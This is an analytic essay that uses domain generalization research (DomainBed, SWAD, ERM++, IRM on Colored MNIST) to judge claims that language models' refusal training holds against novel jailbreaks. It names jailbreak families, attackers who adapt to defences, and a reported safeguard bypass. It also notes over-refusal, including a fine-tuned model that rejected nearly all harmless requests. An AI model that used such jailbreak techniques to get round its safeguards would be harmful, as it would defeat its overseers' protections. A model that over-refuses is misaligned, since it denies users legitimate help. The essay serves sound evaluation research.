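# What domain generalization's disappointing benchmark record implies for safety training against novel attacks

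## Domain generalization, refusal training and the parallel between them

Domain generalization is the branch of machine learning that trains a model on several kinds of data in the hope that it will also work on a kind that was not in its training data. A program that reads scans well in the hospital that supplied its training data may do badly in another, and a self-driving car may drive worse in light or weather that differs from its training data. Researchers have proposed dozens of specialised training methods, but *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared a selection of them under equal conditions and found that none beat ordinary training by more than about one percentage point on average.

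Developers of large language models now depend on a similar hope when they train their models to refuse harmful requests. They want the refusals to hold against manipulations devised after training.

### Domains and ordinary training

A domain is a source or kind of data with its own distribution, such as photographs, sketches, or the scans from one hospital. Take a program that has to name the object in a picture. Its training data are pairs, each made of a picture *x* and the correct label *y*. The model *f* maps a picture to a label, and a loss function ℓ measures how wrong the answer *f(x)* is. Ordinary training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the model with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples:

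$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

If the examples come from several domains, ordinary training pools them. The formula doesn't include which pictures were sketches and which were paintings, and a domain that supplies half the examples gets half the weight in the average. Minimising this average makes sense if future examples will come from the same distribution as the training examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that nobody can test that assumption in advance. The assumption is false by definition when the model is used on a new domain.

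When a model fails in a new domain, the usual cause is its reliance on domain-specific cues, which are regularities that hold in some domains but not in others. Models learn these cues because any regularity in the training data can lower the average loss, including the texture of a surface or the background behind an object. The specialised methods try to discourage this reliance. Some give extra weight to the domains with the largest errors, and others push the model's internal features to have the same distribution in every training domain. Each method assumes that something specific stays constant across domains, which can't be verified without data from the hidden domain.

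The formula leaves some choices open, including hyperparameters, which are settings that the developer fixes before training starts, such as the size of each learning step. Developers usually choose them by training several models with different settings and keeping the one that scores best on a validation set, a batch of examples kept out of training for this purpose. This works when the validation examples resemble the test. In domain generalization, examples from the training domains may differ from the test and favour the wrong settings, while examples from the hidden domain reveal part of the test. Using test-domain data to choose settings is called oracle selection. It is a form of leakage, which means any route by which information about the test reaches training or the choice of settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters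 is incomplete.

A baseline is the simpler method that a new one has to beat. In domain generalization, the natural baseline is ordinary training, and the comparison is fair only if both methods get the same starting model, data and tuning effort.

### Generalization and adaptation

Suppose a developer wants a program that recognises objects in photographs, but has only labelled sketches, cartoons and paintings to train it on. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (2021), a survey of the field, uses this kind of case to explain domain generalization, with photographs as the hidden domain.

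Domain adaptation is the easier problem in which the developer has some photographs, typically without labels. A later survey, *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025), distinguishes the two problems by this access to samples from the target domain. Unlabelled photographs cannot teach the model which picture shows a dog, but a training method can use them to adjust to the lighting, clutter and range of colour that photographs have. Good results in adaptation are therefore weak evidence about generalization.

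The distinction may matter little in practice for image classification because, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz admit, anyone who really needed to classify cartoons would collect and label a small set of them. A developer defending a language model can't collect examples of an attack until someone has invented it and the developer has found out about it.

### Refusal training and the claim about novel attacks

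A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large dataset, which is called pretraining, and developers then train it to act as an assistant. Refusal training is the part of this later training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, either through fine-tuning on example refusals or through reinforcement learning, which rewards the responses that a grader prefers. Companies usually also add classifiers, which are separate systems that monitor a conversation and can block it. Because classifiers are a separate layer of defence, a model with weak refusals can still have strong classifiers around it.

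A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks use a template, a fixed wrapper into which an attacker can insert different harmful requests. An attack family is a group of jailbreaks that use the same technique. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviews techniques including role-play, requests in cipher, requests in other languages, and strings of text found by an automated search with access to the model's internals. When counting attacks, a hundred harmful requests inside one template are a hundred prompts but only one template from one family.

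The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as judged by a person or another model. Some developers publish the complement, a refusal or rejection rate. Developers also measure over-refusal, which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines as "refusing to respond to benign prompts".

This section examines the claim that refusal training carries over to jailbreaks absent from that training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, contains a recent version of this claim. OpenAI used attacker models to build a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half the prompts in each evaluation came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training data. A second test used attackers that converse with the model and change strategy over several turns.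 OpenAI had also held these attackers out of training, described them as "quite different" from the training attackers, and read Astra's improvement as promising evidence that robustness generalizes. It ran both tests without its production classifiers, so the results concern the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days earlier, gives a headline figure of 91.5% for the requests Astra refuses in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

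The evidence for such a claim usually comes from more than one kind of test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the same model cites regression tests, which check that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer work, and new rounds of attack by the company's latest automated attackers. The regression tests are worth running, but they can only show that the model resists attacks OpenAI already knew about.

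Developers need the stronger claim because the list of known attacks is always out of date. In June 2026, for example, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls on that model and its sibling Mythos 5, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 returned only on July 1. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the bypass exposed no capability that weaker models lacked. A new classifier now blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The episode mostly concerns classifiers rather than refusal training, but the developer's position is the same in both. Anthropic trained the new classifier to block the behaviour that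 the Amazon report described, so the patch is a case of adaptation rather than generalization, which would have meant blocking the technique before anyone reported it.

Anthropic also thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. The question to examine is therefore how much of the protection against known attacks carries over to new ones.

Older evidence suggests that how well refusal training generalizes depends on the kind of novelty. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that the refusals of that period's models carried over to other languages and to some encodings of the input, but often failed when a request was put in the past tense. Fine-tuning on past-tense examples fixed the problem, but this is again adaptation, because the model was trained on the kind of request it had failed to refuse. Developers have since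 replaced those models, but the result is still useful because few people would have guessed that refusals would fail more often after a change of tense than after a change of language.

### What corresponds to what

Some researchers work in both fields. Robey's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, has one part on models that must handle unseen distributions and another on attacks and defences for language models.

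| Image recognition | Refusal training |
|---|---|
| Training domains, such as sketches, cartoons and paintings | Known attack families |
| Hidden domain, such as photographs | Novel attack |
| Domain-specific cue, such as the heavy outlines of cartoons | Template wording |
| Accuracy (higher is better) | Attack success rate (lower is better) |

The third row is the most important to the argument. Refusal training on jailbreaks shows the model many harmful requests in a limited number of templates. The model can lower its training loss by recognising either the harm in the request or the template, and the two solutions look the same on known templates. A model that has learned the template will comply with a harmful request in an unfamiliar one and tend to refuse a harmless request in a familiar one. The image classifier that relies on outlines fails in the same way on photographs.

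### Where the parallel strains

Unlike the photographs in an image benchmark, attackers adapt to the model they face. Average performance over a few hidden domains is a reasonable summary of how an image classifier will fare, but an attacker can try many techniques and keep the one that works, or design an attack around a particular defence. The relevant measure is therefore closer to the worst case than to the average, and a determined attacker can still succeed against a model that does well on average against new attack families. OpenAI scores its multi-turn test on this principle, so that with a budget of *n* attempts the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. In *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, judged that Astra had improved on this measure but was still far from 100%.

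Pretraining makes it unclear whether a domain is really hidden from a language model. The model is trained on much of the text on the public internet, including discussions of jailbreaks. An attack that is absent from the refusal training may therefore be present in the pretraining data, where it might help the model recognise the manipulation or might teach it how to write a compliant answer. The closest documented example is from a capability test, ExploitBench, which covers developing exploits from known software vulnerabilities. Astra scored 100%, and OpenAI was worried enough about contamination to build another version from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. Few tests of jailbreak defences take an equivalent precaution, although it is often easy to establish when an attack first became public.

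Finally, a language model that refuses every request gets a perfect score if attack success rate is the only measure, whereas an image classifier that calls every picture a dog gets a poor accuracy score. Obidov and colleagues came close to producing such a language model when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1, an open model from Meta, on 30 examples, half of them harmful and half harmless. The share of attack prompts it rejected rose from 87.47% to 98.68%, but the share of harmless instructions it answered fell from 99.4% to 4.4%. A major developer would use far more examples, and the trade-off is not inevitable. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. Still, an attack success rate is not very informative without an over-refusal rate.

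### Four questions about any result

How much a test shows about novel attacks depends on what was held out of training. New harmful requests in an old template test very little. A new template from a known family tests more, and a wholly new family comes closest to the situation the claim describes. In OpenAI's fixed set, only the half from the held-out attacker bears on novel attacks. Even there, the two attacker models may have found the same techniques, so holding out an attacker doesn't guarantee that a family of attacks was held out, which is the separation that matters.

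A test is no longer held out if developers use its results to repair the model before the final score, though they have good reason to repair faults as soon as testers find them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case involving the successor model. An early variant, with the system-level classifiers switched off, rarely refused the requests in a benchmark on evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. The second score shows improvement on those requests, but it is much weaker evidence about requests OpenAI had not heard of than an equally high first score would have been. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own tests had also found regressions in jailbreak resistance, and that the company changed the model's refusal boundaries in response.

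OpenAI's attackers wrote the fixed prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says that lower scores for those models are expected. Astra, as Mowshowitz puts it, gets to "move last". If OpenAI built its cybersecurity tests the same way, part of the gap between 59% and 91.5% exists because the prompts were written to defeat the earlier models. A better baseline than the earlier models would be the same model with ordinary refusal training in place of the new technique, tested on prompts that nobody had tuned against either version. Outsiders cannot run that comparison on a closed model, and developers seldom publish it.

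With 100 harmful requests and an attack success rate of 10%, the standard error is three percentage points, so a rival defence at 14% may be no worse. Training adds more randomness, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured by running their entire study three times with new hyperparameters, initial weights and data splits. The number of attack families sets a tighter limit than the number of prompts. Obidov and colleagues test on 2,115 harmful prompts, but these come from nine attacks, six of which were absent from training, so the sample size for a claim about new kinds of attack is closer to six.

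## DomainBed: eight specialised methods against ordinary training

Published results in domain generalization improved quickly in the years before 2020. On PACS, a standard set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best published accuracy on hidden domains rose from 69% in 2017 to 84% in 2019. But Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles from the preceding decade and found that the results could not be properly compared, because the papers used different datasets, network sizes and rules for choosing hyperparameters. Some papers didn't explain how the hyperparameters were chosen, so readers could not rule out tuning on the test domain.

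Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore built DomainBed, an open-source test suite that trains every method with the same data, network and tuning budget. The first version of their study, from July 2020, covers nine algorithms, of which eight are specialised methods and one is ordinary training. An enlarged version, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2021, covers fourteen. The figures below come from the first version unless stated otherwise.

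### The datasets and the methods

Five of DomainBed's seven datasets consist of real pictures. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dogs and horses. VLCS combines 10,729 photographs from four older collections. Office-Home has 15,588 pictures of objects in 65 classes, divided into art, clip art, product shots and ordinary photographs. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap photographs of wild animals, and its domains are the four places where they were taken, so the model has to recognise a species in an unfamiliar setting. DomainNet is the largest, with 586,575 images in 345 classes and six domains, from photographs to quick drawings.

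The other two datasets are artificial variants of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle in each domain. Colored MNIST colours the digits, and the relation between colour and label changes from domain to domain.

Five of the eight specialised methods add some form of penalty to the average loss that ordinary training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,P(f)$$

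The penalty *P(f)* grows when a quantity that should stay constant differs between the training domains. This quantity is usually a property of the features, the network's internal numerical representation of a picture. The hyperparameter λ sets the weight of the penalty, and when λ is close to zero, the method is almost the same as ordinary training. The other three methods change the weighting, the examples or the training procedure.

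| Method | What it does with the training domains |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | Pools them and minimises the average error |
| Group distributionally robust optimization (DRO) | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors |
| Inter-domain Mixup | Trains on blends of two images, and of their labels, from different domains |
| Meta-learning (MLDG) | Rehearses the move to a new domain by treating some training domains as if they were hidden |
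| Domain-adversarial network (DANN) | Makes the features so alike across domains that a second network can't tell the domains apart |
| Conditional version (C-DANN) | Does the same within each class |
| CORAL | Keeps the mean and covariance of the features constant |
| MMD | Keeps the whole distribution of the features constant, according to a statistical distance |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Seeks features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain |

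For the real pictures, every method started from ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network pretrained on about 1.2 million labelled images from ImageNet. The digit datasets used a smaller network. Each experiment held out one domain, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the held-out one. This was repeated for every domain.

For each method and each hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. These included settings common to all methods, such as the learning rate, so ordinary training had as many attempts as the specialised methods. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Twenty draws seem to have been enough. In the enlarged version, ordinary training on PACS scored 85.2% with 100 draws, against 85.5% with 20.

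### Three ways of choosing the settings

Each search produces 20 trained models, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for choosing one. Suppose photographs are the hidden domain and the training domains are sketches, cartoons and paintings.

In training-domain validation, researchers set aside a fifth of the sketches, cartoons and paintings and pick the model with the highest accuracy on that fifth. This takes little compute, but they have to assume that a model that does well on new sketches will also do well on photographs.

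Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the real problem more closely. For each combination of settings, it trains three models, one without sketches, one without cartoons and one without paintings, and tests each on the domain it lacked. The combination with the best average score is then used to train a final model on all three domains. This method assumes that photographs differ from the training domains roughly as those domains differ from each other. It also requires several extra training runs per combination, and each trial model learns from one fewer domain. For refusal training, the equivalent would be to leave out each known attack family in turn while choosing the settings.

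Oracle selection picks the model that does best on a fifth of the photographs themselves. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid way to benchmark, but included it to see how much selection could improve. They limited the leakage by testing each combination of settings on those photographs only once, at the end of training. Without some limit, the result would be meaningless, because a researcher could train on the photographs.

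This part of the study suggests that whoever proposes a method should specify how to choose its settings, as part of the method. Researchers who use oracle selection should say so, state how they limited access to the test domain, and never compare the result with a baseline tuned without an oracle.

### What the comparison found

The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over all hidden domains and then over the seven datasets.

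| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| Mixup | 67.1 | 63.6 | 69.0 |
| MLDG | 66.8 | 64.2 | 69.1 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 61.2 | 68.2 |
| C-DANN | 66.1 | 61.1 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| DRO | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

The largest gain by any specialised method over ordinary training was 0.2 points when models were selected by training-domain validation, 0.9 by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation and 0.5 by the oracle. Losses were larger. DRO came last under training-domain validation, mainly because it trailed ordinary training by 7.5 points on DomainNet.

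Training-domain validation may pick the wrong settings for the specialised methods, but the oracle column shows that this doesn't fully explain why they don't pull ahead of ordinary training. When settings were selected using the test domain, ordinary training and CORAL both gained 1.9 points. MMD and IRM gained more, but their lead comes entirely from Colored MNIST, which is a special case.

However, a tie here is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks. Most of them have settings under which they behave like ordinary training, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out in the enlarged version, so the search can select a small penalty when a larger one doesn't help. The result shows that the penalty helped little on these datasets, not that it has no effect on what the model learns.

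The enlarged version adds five more specialised methods and raises the number of trained models to 58,000. Under training-domain validation, ordinary training averages 66.6 and the best method, CORAL, averages 67.5. Under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, CORAL leads ordinary training by 1.8 points, 65.0 to 63.2. This contradicts the claim, repeated in the text, that no method gains more than one point under any selection rule. Nearly two thirds of the lead comes from Terra Incognita and Colored MNIST, where CORAL's standard errors are 1.7 and 2.8 points, so the lead may well be noise.

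Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also report that no improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level. With only three repetitions, a significance test has little power and would miss a small real gain. On Office-Home, for example, CORAL beat ordinary training by 2.2 points, with standard errors of only 0.3. Their advice allows for such a gain, since they recommend either ordinary training, as the safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average.

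The two versions also show how unstable such rankings are. MMD was within 0.2 points of ordinary training in the first version and came last of fourteen in the second, 3.3 points behind. Nearly all of its fall came from Terra Incognita and from DomainNet, where its accuracy dropped from 39.4 to 23.4 with a standard error of 9.5. A paper that reported a single run of MMD could have supported very different conclusions about it, depending on the run.

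### Why the earlier gains disappeared

MLDG averaged 70.0% accuracy on PACS in its original 2018 results. In DomainBed the same algorithm reaches 84.8%, and ordinary training reaches 85.7%. MLDG's gain of almost 15 points therefore came from factors other than the algorithm, and anyone comparing methods without holding those factors fixed could easily have credited the algorithm with the gain.

Network size matters most among the factors that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured. Much of the earlier work used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. Switching ordinary training from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 raised its average by 3.7 points. That average includes two datasets of digits, which use a different network either way. On the other five datasets, the gain is about five points, several times what any specialised method achieved.

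Data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the pictures, added only 0.5 points. DomainBed crops and mirrors the pictures, changes their colours and occasionally converts them to grey. The full effect of augmentation is probably larger, because the pretrained networks had already learned from augmented images.

Tuning is harder to quantify. Researchers who propose a method have a strong incentive to find good settings for it and much less incentive to tune the baseline as carefully. DomainBed removes this difference in effort by giving each algorithm the same number of random draws of hyperparameter settings.

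Undisclosed selection on the test domain could by itself account for gains as large as those papers used to report. Oracle selection, which uses test-domain data to choose the model, adds about two points to ordinary training's score, and it added 2.8 in the larger PACS search. If a "new method" is tuned on the test domain and its baseline is not, the method will lead by two or three points even if the two are identical. The same would happen in a comparison of two refusal-trained models if the developer chose only one model's checkpoint by its score on the supposedly novel attacks.

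Error bars usually reflected only the random starting weights, not the luck of the hyperparameter search, so they gave little protection against mistaking a lucky search for a better method. If the search happens to find a good combination, the method will look better in every repetition that reuses it. Each of the three DomainBed runs drew new hyperparameters, so DomainBed's error bars include that luck.

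The usual version of Rotated MNIST also leaks test data into training. All its domains are built from the same 1,000 digits, so the model is trained on each test digit at other angles. DomainBed gives each domain different digits.

It is unknown how much each factor contributed to any particular paper's results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say they only suspect which factors made their baseline strong, and they isolated the effects of only the network and the augmentation. They also say that their result "does not refute prior work", since some methods might still beat ordinary training if their inventors gave them the same improvements. In the enlarged version, they add that a broad negative claim can hold only for a specific experimental setting, and that readers must judge whether theirs is relevant.

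Ordinary training beat the best published results on average, by 81.9% to 81.6% over four datasets, but the results on PACS are a reason for some caution. Ordinary training scored 85.5% there, while a method called RSC had reported 87.8%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC themselves, it scored 85.2%. Either selection inflated the original figure or their implementation missed something that made RSC work, and we can't tell which from the published numbers.

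### Methods that later beat the baseline

The first convincing improvement under a similar protocol came within a year, with *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021). Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to lower the loss. *SWAD* started from the observation that training can stop in a narrow valley, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, or in a wide one, where it barely changes the loss. A new domain shifts the valley somewhat, so a model in the middle of a wide one should lose less accuracy.

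Cha and colleagues express this through a worst-case loss. If θ stands for the weights and $\hat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta)$ for the average training loss, then

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}^{\gamma}(\theta)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal{E}}(\theta+\Delta)$$

is the highest loss within a distance γ of θ. They prove that the expected loss on a new domain is below the sum of this quantity, a term for the difference between the training domains and the new one, and a statistical term. The theorem is a motivation more than a guarantee. Nobody can compute the middle term without data from the new domain, and Cha and colleagues concede that the statistical term becomes infinite as γ approaches zero.

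SWAD (stochastic weight averaging densely) runs ordinary training and averages the weights from every step over a stretch that begins when the validation loss stops falling. The stretch ends when that loss has risen clearly above its level at the start of the stretch. The validation data come from the training domains, so the procedure doesn't use the hidden domain. The averaged weights tend to lie near the middle of the valley, whereas ordinary training usually stops at its edge.

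SWAD averaged 66.9% on the five datasets of real pictures, against 63.3% for ordinary training in the enlarged DomainBed study. This 3.6-point gap overstates the effect of weight averaging, because Cha and colleagues also tripled the number of training steps on DomainNet after finding the original number too small. When they reran ordinary training with the longer schedule and their own reduced search, it reached 64.2%. SWAD's gain over that baseline is 2.7 points, still much larger than any gain in the original comparison.

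Another experiment on PACS tested whether SWAD simply improves image recognition in general. Several standard techniques raised accuracy on new pictures from the training domains without helping on the hidden one. CutMix, which pastes pieces of one picture into another, raised accuracy on such pictures from 96.6% to 97.6% but lowered it on the hidden domain from 85.3% to 83.8%. SWAD raised both, to 97.7% and 87.1%. This counts against Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's suggestion that accuracy on unfamiliar data depends mainly on accuracy on familiar data.

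SWAD improves domain generalization, but it gives little support to the idea of treating domains specially. It minimises the same pooled average loss as ordinary training and uses the domain labels only to put equal numbers of images from each domain into every training batch. Cha and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that methods which make more use of the labels might do better. Adding CORAL, which does so, raised SWAD's average accuracy from 66.9% to 67.3%.

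*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) took the argument further by testing how well ordinary training performs when every part of it is tuned. The method trains until the validation score stops improving, then trains again with the validation images included, averaging the weights along the way. It starts from a better pretrained network, trains the new final layer alone for a few hundred steps before training the rest, and unfreezes some normalisation statistics that earlier work had kept fixed. None of these steps penalises differences between domains.

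ERM++ averaged 68.9% on the five datasets. The best earlier result was 68.1%, from combining SWAD with MIRO, a method that keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained model. But the lead depends on which pretrained weights ERM++ starts from. With the older weights that the rival methods had used, it scored 67.6%, half a point below the best of them. Teterwak and colleagues reasonably describe this as matching earlier work. Weight averaging helped ERM++ the most, and without it, its average score fell to 65.9%.

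What happened to the other methods on the stronger baseline is more telling.

| Method added | Gain over ordinary training | Gain over ERM++ |
|---|---|---|
| MIRO | 1.7 points | 0.5 points |
| DiWA | 3.8 points | 0.4 points |

DiWA averages the weights of many separately trained models and takes about 15 times the computation of a short ERM++ run. Most of its benefit disappears when the baseline also uses weight averaging, presumably because the two have much the same effect. So the gains of 2021 and 2022 were real, but they weren't additive, and a better recipe for ordinary training captured most of them. A developer who tests a new safety-training technique on top of a mediocre refusal-training recipe similarly risks measuring a gain that a better recipe would have produced anyway.

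Teterwak and colleagues also found evidence against the DomainBed study's conjecture that a pretrained network's accuracy on ImageNet mainly determines how well it generalizes to new domains. One heavily tuned ResNet-50 scored 80.4% on ImageNet and 62.3% on the hidden domains, while the standard version scored 76.1% and 66.6%.

### The record in 2025 and 2026

DomainBed is still the usual test. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows its protocol, with the same ResNet-50, training-domain validation and the five datasets of real pictures, but uses the longer DomainNet schedule that Cha and colleagues introduced. *High-Rate Mixout* (2025) treats it as established that weight averaging and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models, outperform ordinary training but require training many models. It describes CORAL (2016) as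 the strongest of the methods that look for constant features.

Newer specialised methods do report gains, but the size of those gains depends heavily on the baseline. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists PACS averages of 83.8% for ordinary training, 83.5% for CORAL, 85.5% for Fishr, which aligns the training gradients of different domains, and 86.4% for SAGM, which looks for wide valleys. Fishr's 1.7-point lead would disappear against the 85.5% that ordinary training achieved in the enlarged DomainBed study, and both Fishr and SAGM are well below ERM++'s 89.8%. The paper's Terra Incognita figures for ordinary training, including the standard errors, match those of July 2020 to the decimal at all four locations, so they were probably copied. Copying published baselines is common and saves a lot of computation, but it may mean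 that new methods are compared with a baseline that is six years old.

Researchers also still choose settings on the test domain. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method beats ordinary training on all the real datasets, using this oracle selection throughout. The paper discloses this and tries 20 combinations of settings for each method, in line with DomainBed's second recommendation. The comparison is fair on those terms, but it doesn't show that anyone could find the winning settings without data from the test domain.

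*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (October 2026) is another case of a new method being compared with a weak baseline. Its method beats ordinary training by 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on Office-Home. These tests freeze the pretrained network and train only what sits on top of it. This isolates the effect of the training objective, but it leaves ordinary training with only 62.2% on PACS. When the whole network was trained, with photographs as the hidden domain, the new method scored 95.0% and ordinary training 95.1%. Photographs are the easiest domain in PACS and leave little room for improvement, so this one test can't rule out gains elsewhere. But it suggests that the advantage in the main results depends on freezing the network, which few practitioners would choose to do.

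The same sensitivity appears outside image recognition. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), which covers models that infer what people are doing from their phones' sensors, notes that how effective domain generalization methods appear depends strongly on the evaluation protocol. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits DomainBed with turning the field's attention to rigorous evaluation and uses it as the model for a similar study of systems that combine several kinds of input.

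One of two criticisms of the benchmark itself concerns pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) lists pretrained weights among the remaining defects of DomainBed's protocol. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) doubt that the recent rise in scores reflects better methods at all.

The other criticism is that the finding that ordinary training is so hard to beat is an artifact of the datasets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful change in the domain-specific cues that specialised methods are meant to suppress, and that on those benchmarks a model that does better on familiar data usually does better on unfamiliar data too. A companion study,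 *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), shows that this pattern can arise from averaging over very different test examples, which hides the failures.

If this reply is right, DomainBed tested ordinary training on new domains where the shortcuts a model learns mostly still work. Someone attacking a language model looks for an input where those shortcuts fail. Ordinary refusal training could therefore do worse against novel attacks than ordinary training's benchmark record suggests, and a method that removed the shortcuts could improve results more than it could on PACS.

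## Colored MNIST: an advantage that came from choosing settings on the test domain

One DomainBed dataset, Colored MNIST, contains a harmful shortcut, because a digit's colour predicts its label in some domains and misleads in another. It is also the only dataset on which a specialised method beat ordinary training by a wide margin. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings on the test domain, invariant risk minimization (IRM) averaged 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training. On the other six datasets, no specialised method led by more than 2.4 points under any selection rule.

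That lead nearly disappeared when settings were chosen without test-domain data. IRM scored 51.8% against 52.0% for ordinary training under training-domain validation, and 36.3% against 34.2% under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.

### How colour misleads a classifier

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset. The task is to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so even a classifier that recognizes every digit is right only 75% of the time. Each digit is red or green, and the colour matches the label in 90% of cases in one training domain and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain, reversing the relation.

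Suppose one model has learned to go by colour and another by shape. Their expected accuracies, in per cent, follow directly from these numbers.

| Model | 90% domain | 80% domain | Pooled validation | Reversed domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by colour | 90 | 80 | 85 | 10 |
| Goes by shape | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

When colour and shape disagree in the pooled training data, colour is right about 65% of the time. The most accurate rule therefore always follows colour, and a model can't improve on that rule's 85% accuracy by combining the two cues. A developer who keeps the model with the best validation accuracy will therefore reject the one that works on the reversed domain, and more validation data would only make that mistake more likely.

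Real networks behave much as this arithmetic predicts. In the original experiments, ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the reversed one. A network trained on grey versions of the same pictures scored 73.0% in the reversed domain, so shape is easy enough to learn once the colour is removed. *Supervised Contrastive Learning of Environment-Invariant Representations* (2025) also finds a negative correlation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data in a version with graded colours in training and white digits in the test, so the conflict isn't limited to two colours.

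### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a training method that could discover the problem with colour by itself. The clue is that colour is 90% reliable in one training domain and 80% in the other, while shape is equally reliable in both. Their method divides the model into a representation Φ, which turns the picture into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into an answer. If $R^e$ is the average loss in training domain *e*, the objective is

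$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

The condition requires one classifier to be the best possible choice in every training domain. No classifier can meet it if the features include colour, because colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one domain and 80% in the other. A classifier can meet it if the features include only shape, which predicts the label 75% of the time in both domains.

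This problem is hard to solve, since every domain's condition contains a minimisation of its own. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes *w* at the number 1, treats Φ as the whole model and replaces the condition with a penalty:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}\Big]$$

The gradient measures how the loss in one domain would change if all the model's outputs became slightly larger or smaller. If it is zero, the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident in that domain.

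A simplified version of the dataset shows how the penalty works. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) replaces each picture with two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and codes the labels as +1 and −1. With half the squared error as the loss, the best model that uses only colour outputs ±0.7. Its gradient is −0.07 in the 90% domain, where its outputs are too small in magnitude, and +0.07 in the 80% domain, where they are too large. The best model that uses only shape outputs ±0.5 and has a gradient of zero in both domains.

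But the colour model also has the lower loss, 0.51 against 0.75 when summed over the two domains. Its penalty is only 0.0098 before multiplication by λ, so the shape model achieves a lower objective only when λ exceeds about 25. The choice of λ therefore largely determines which cue the model uses, and training-domain validation favours a small λ.

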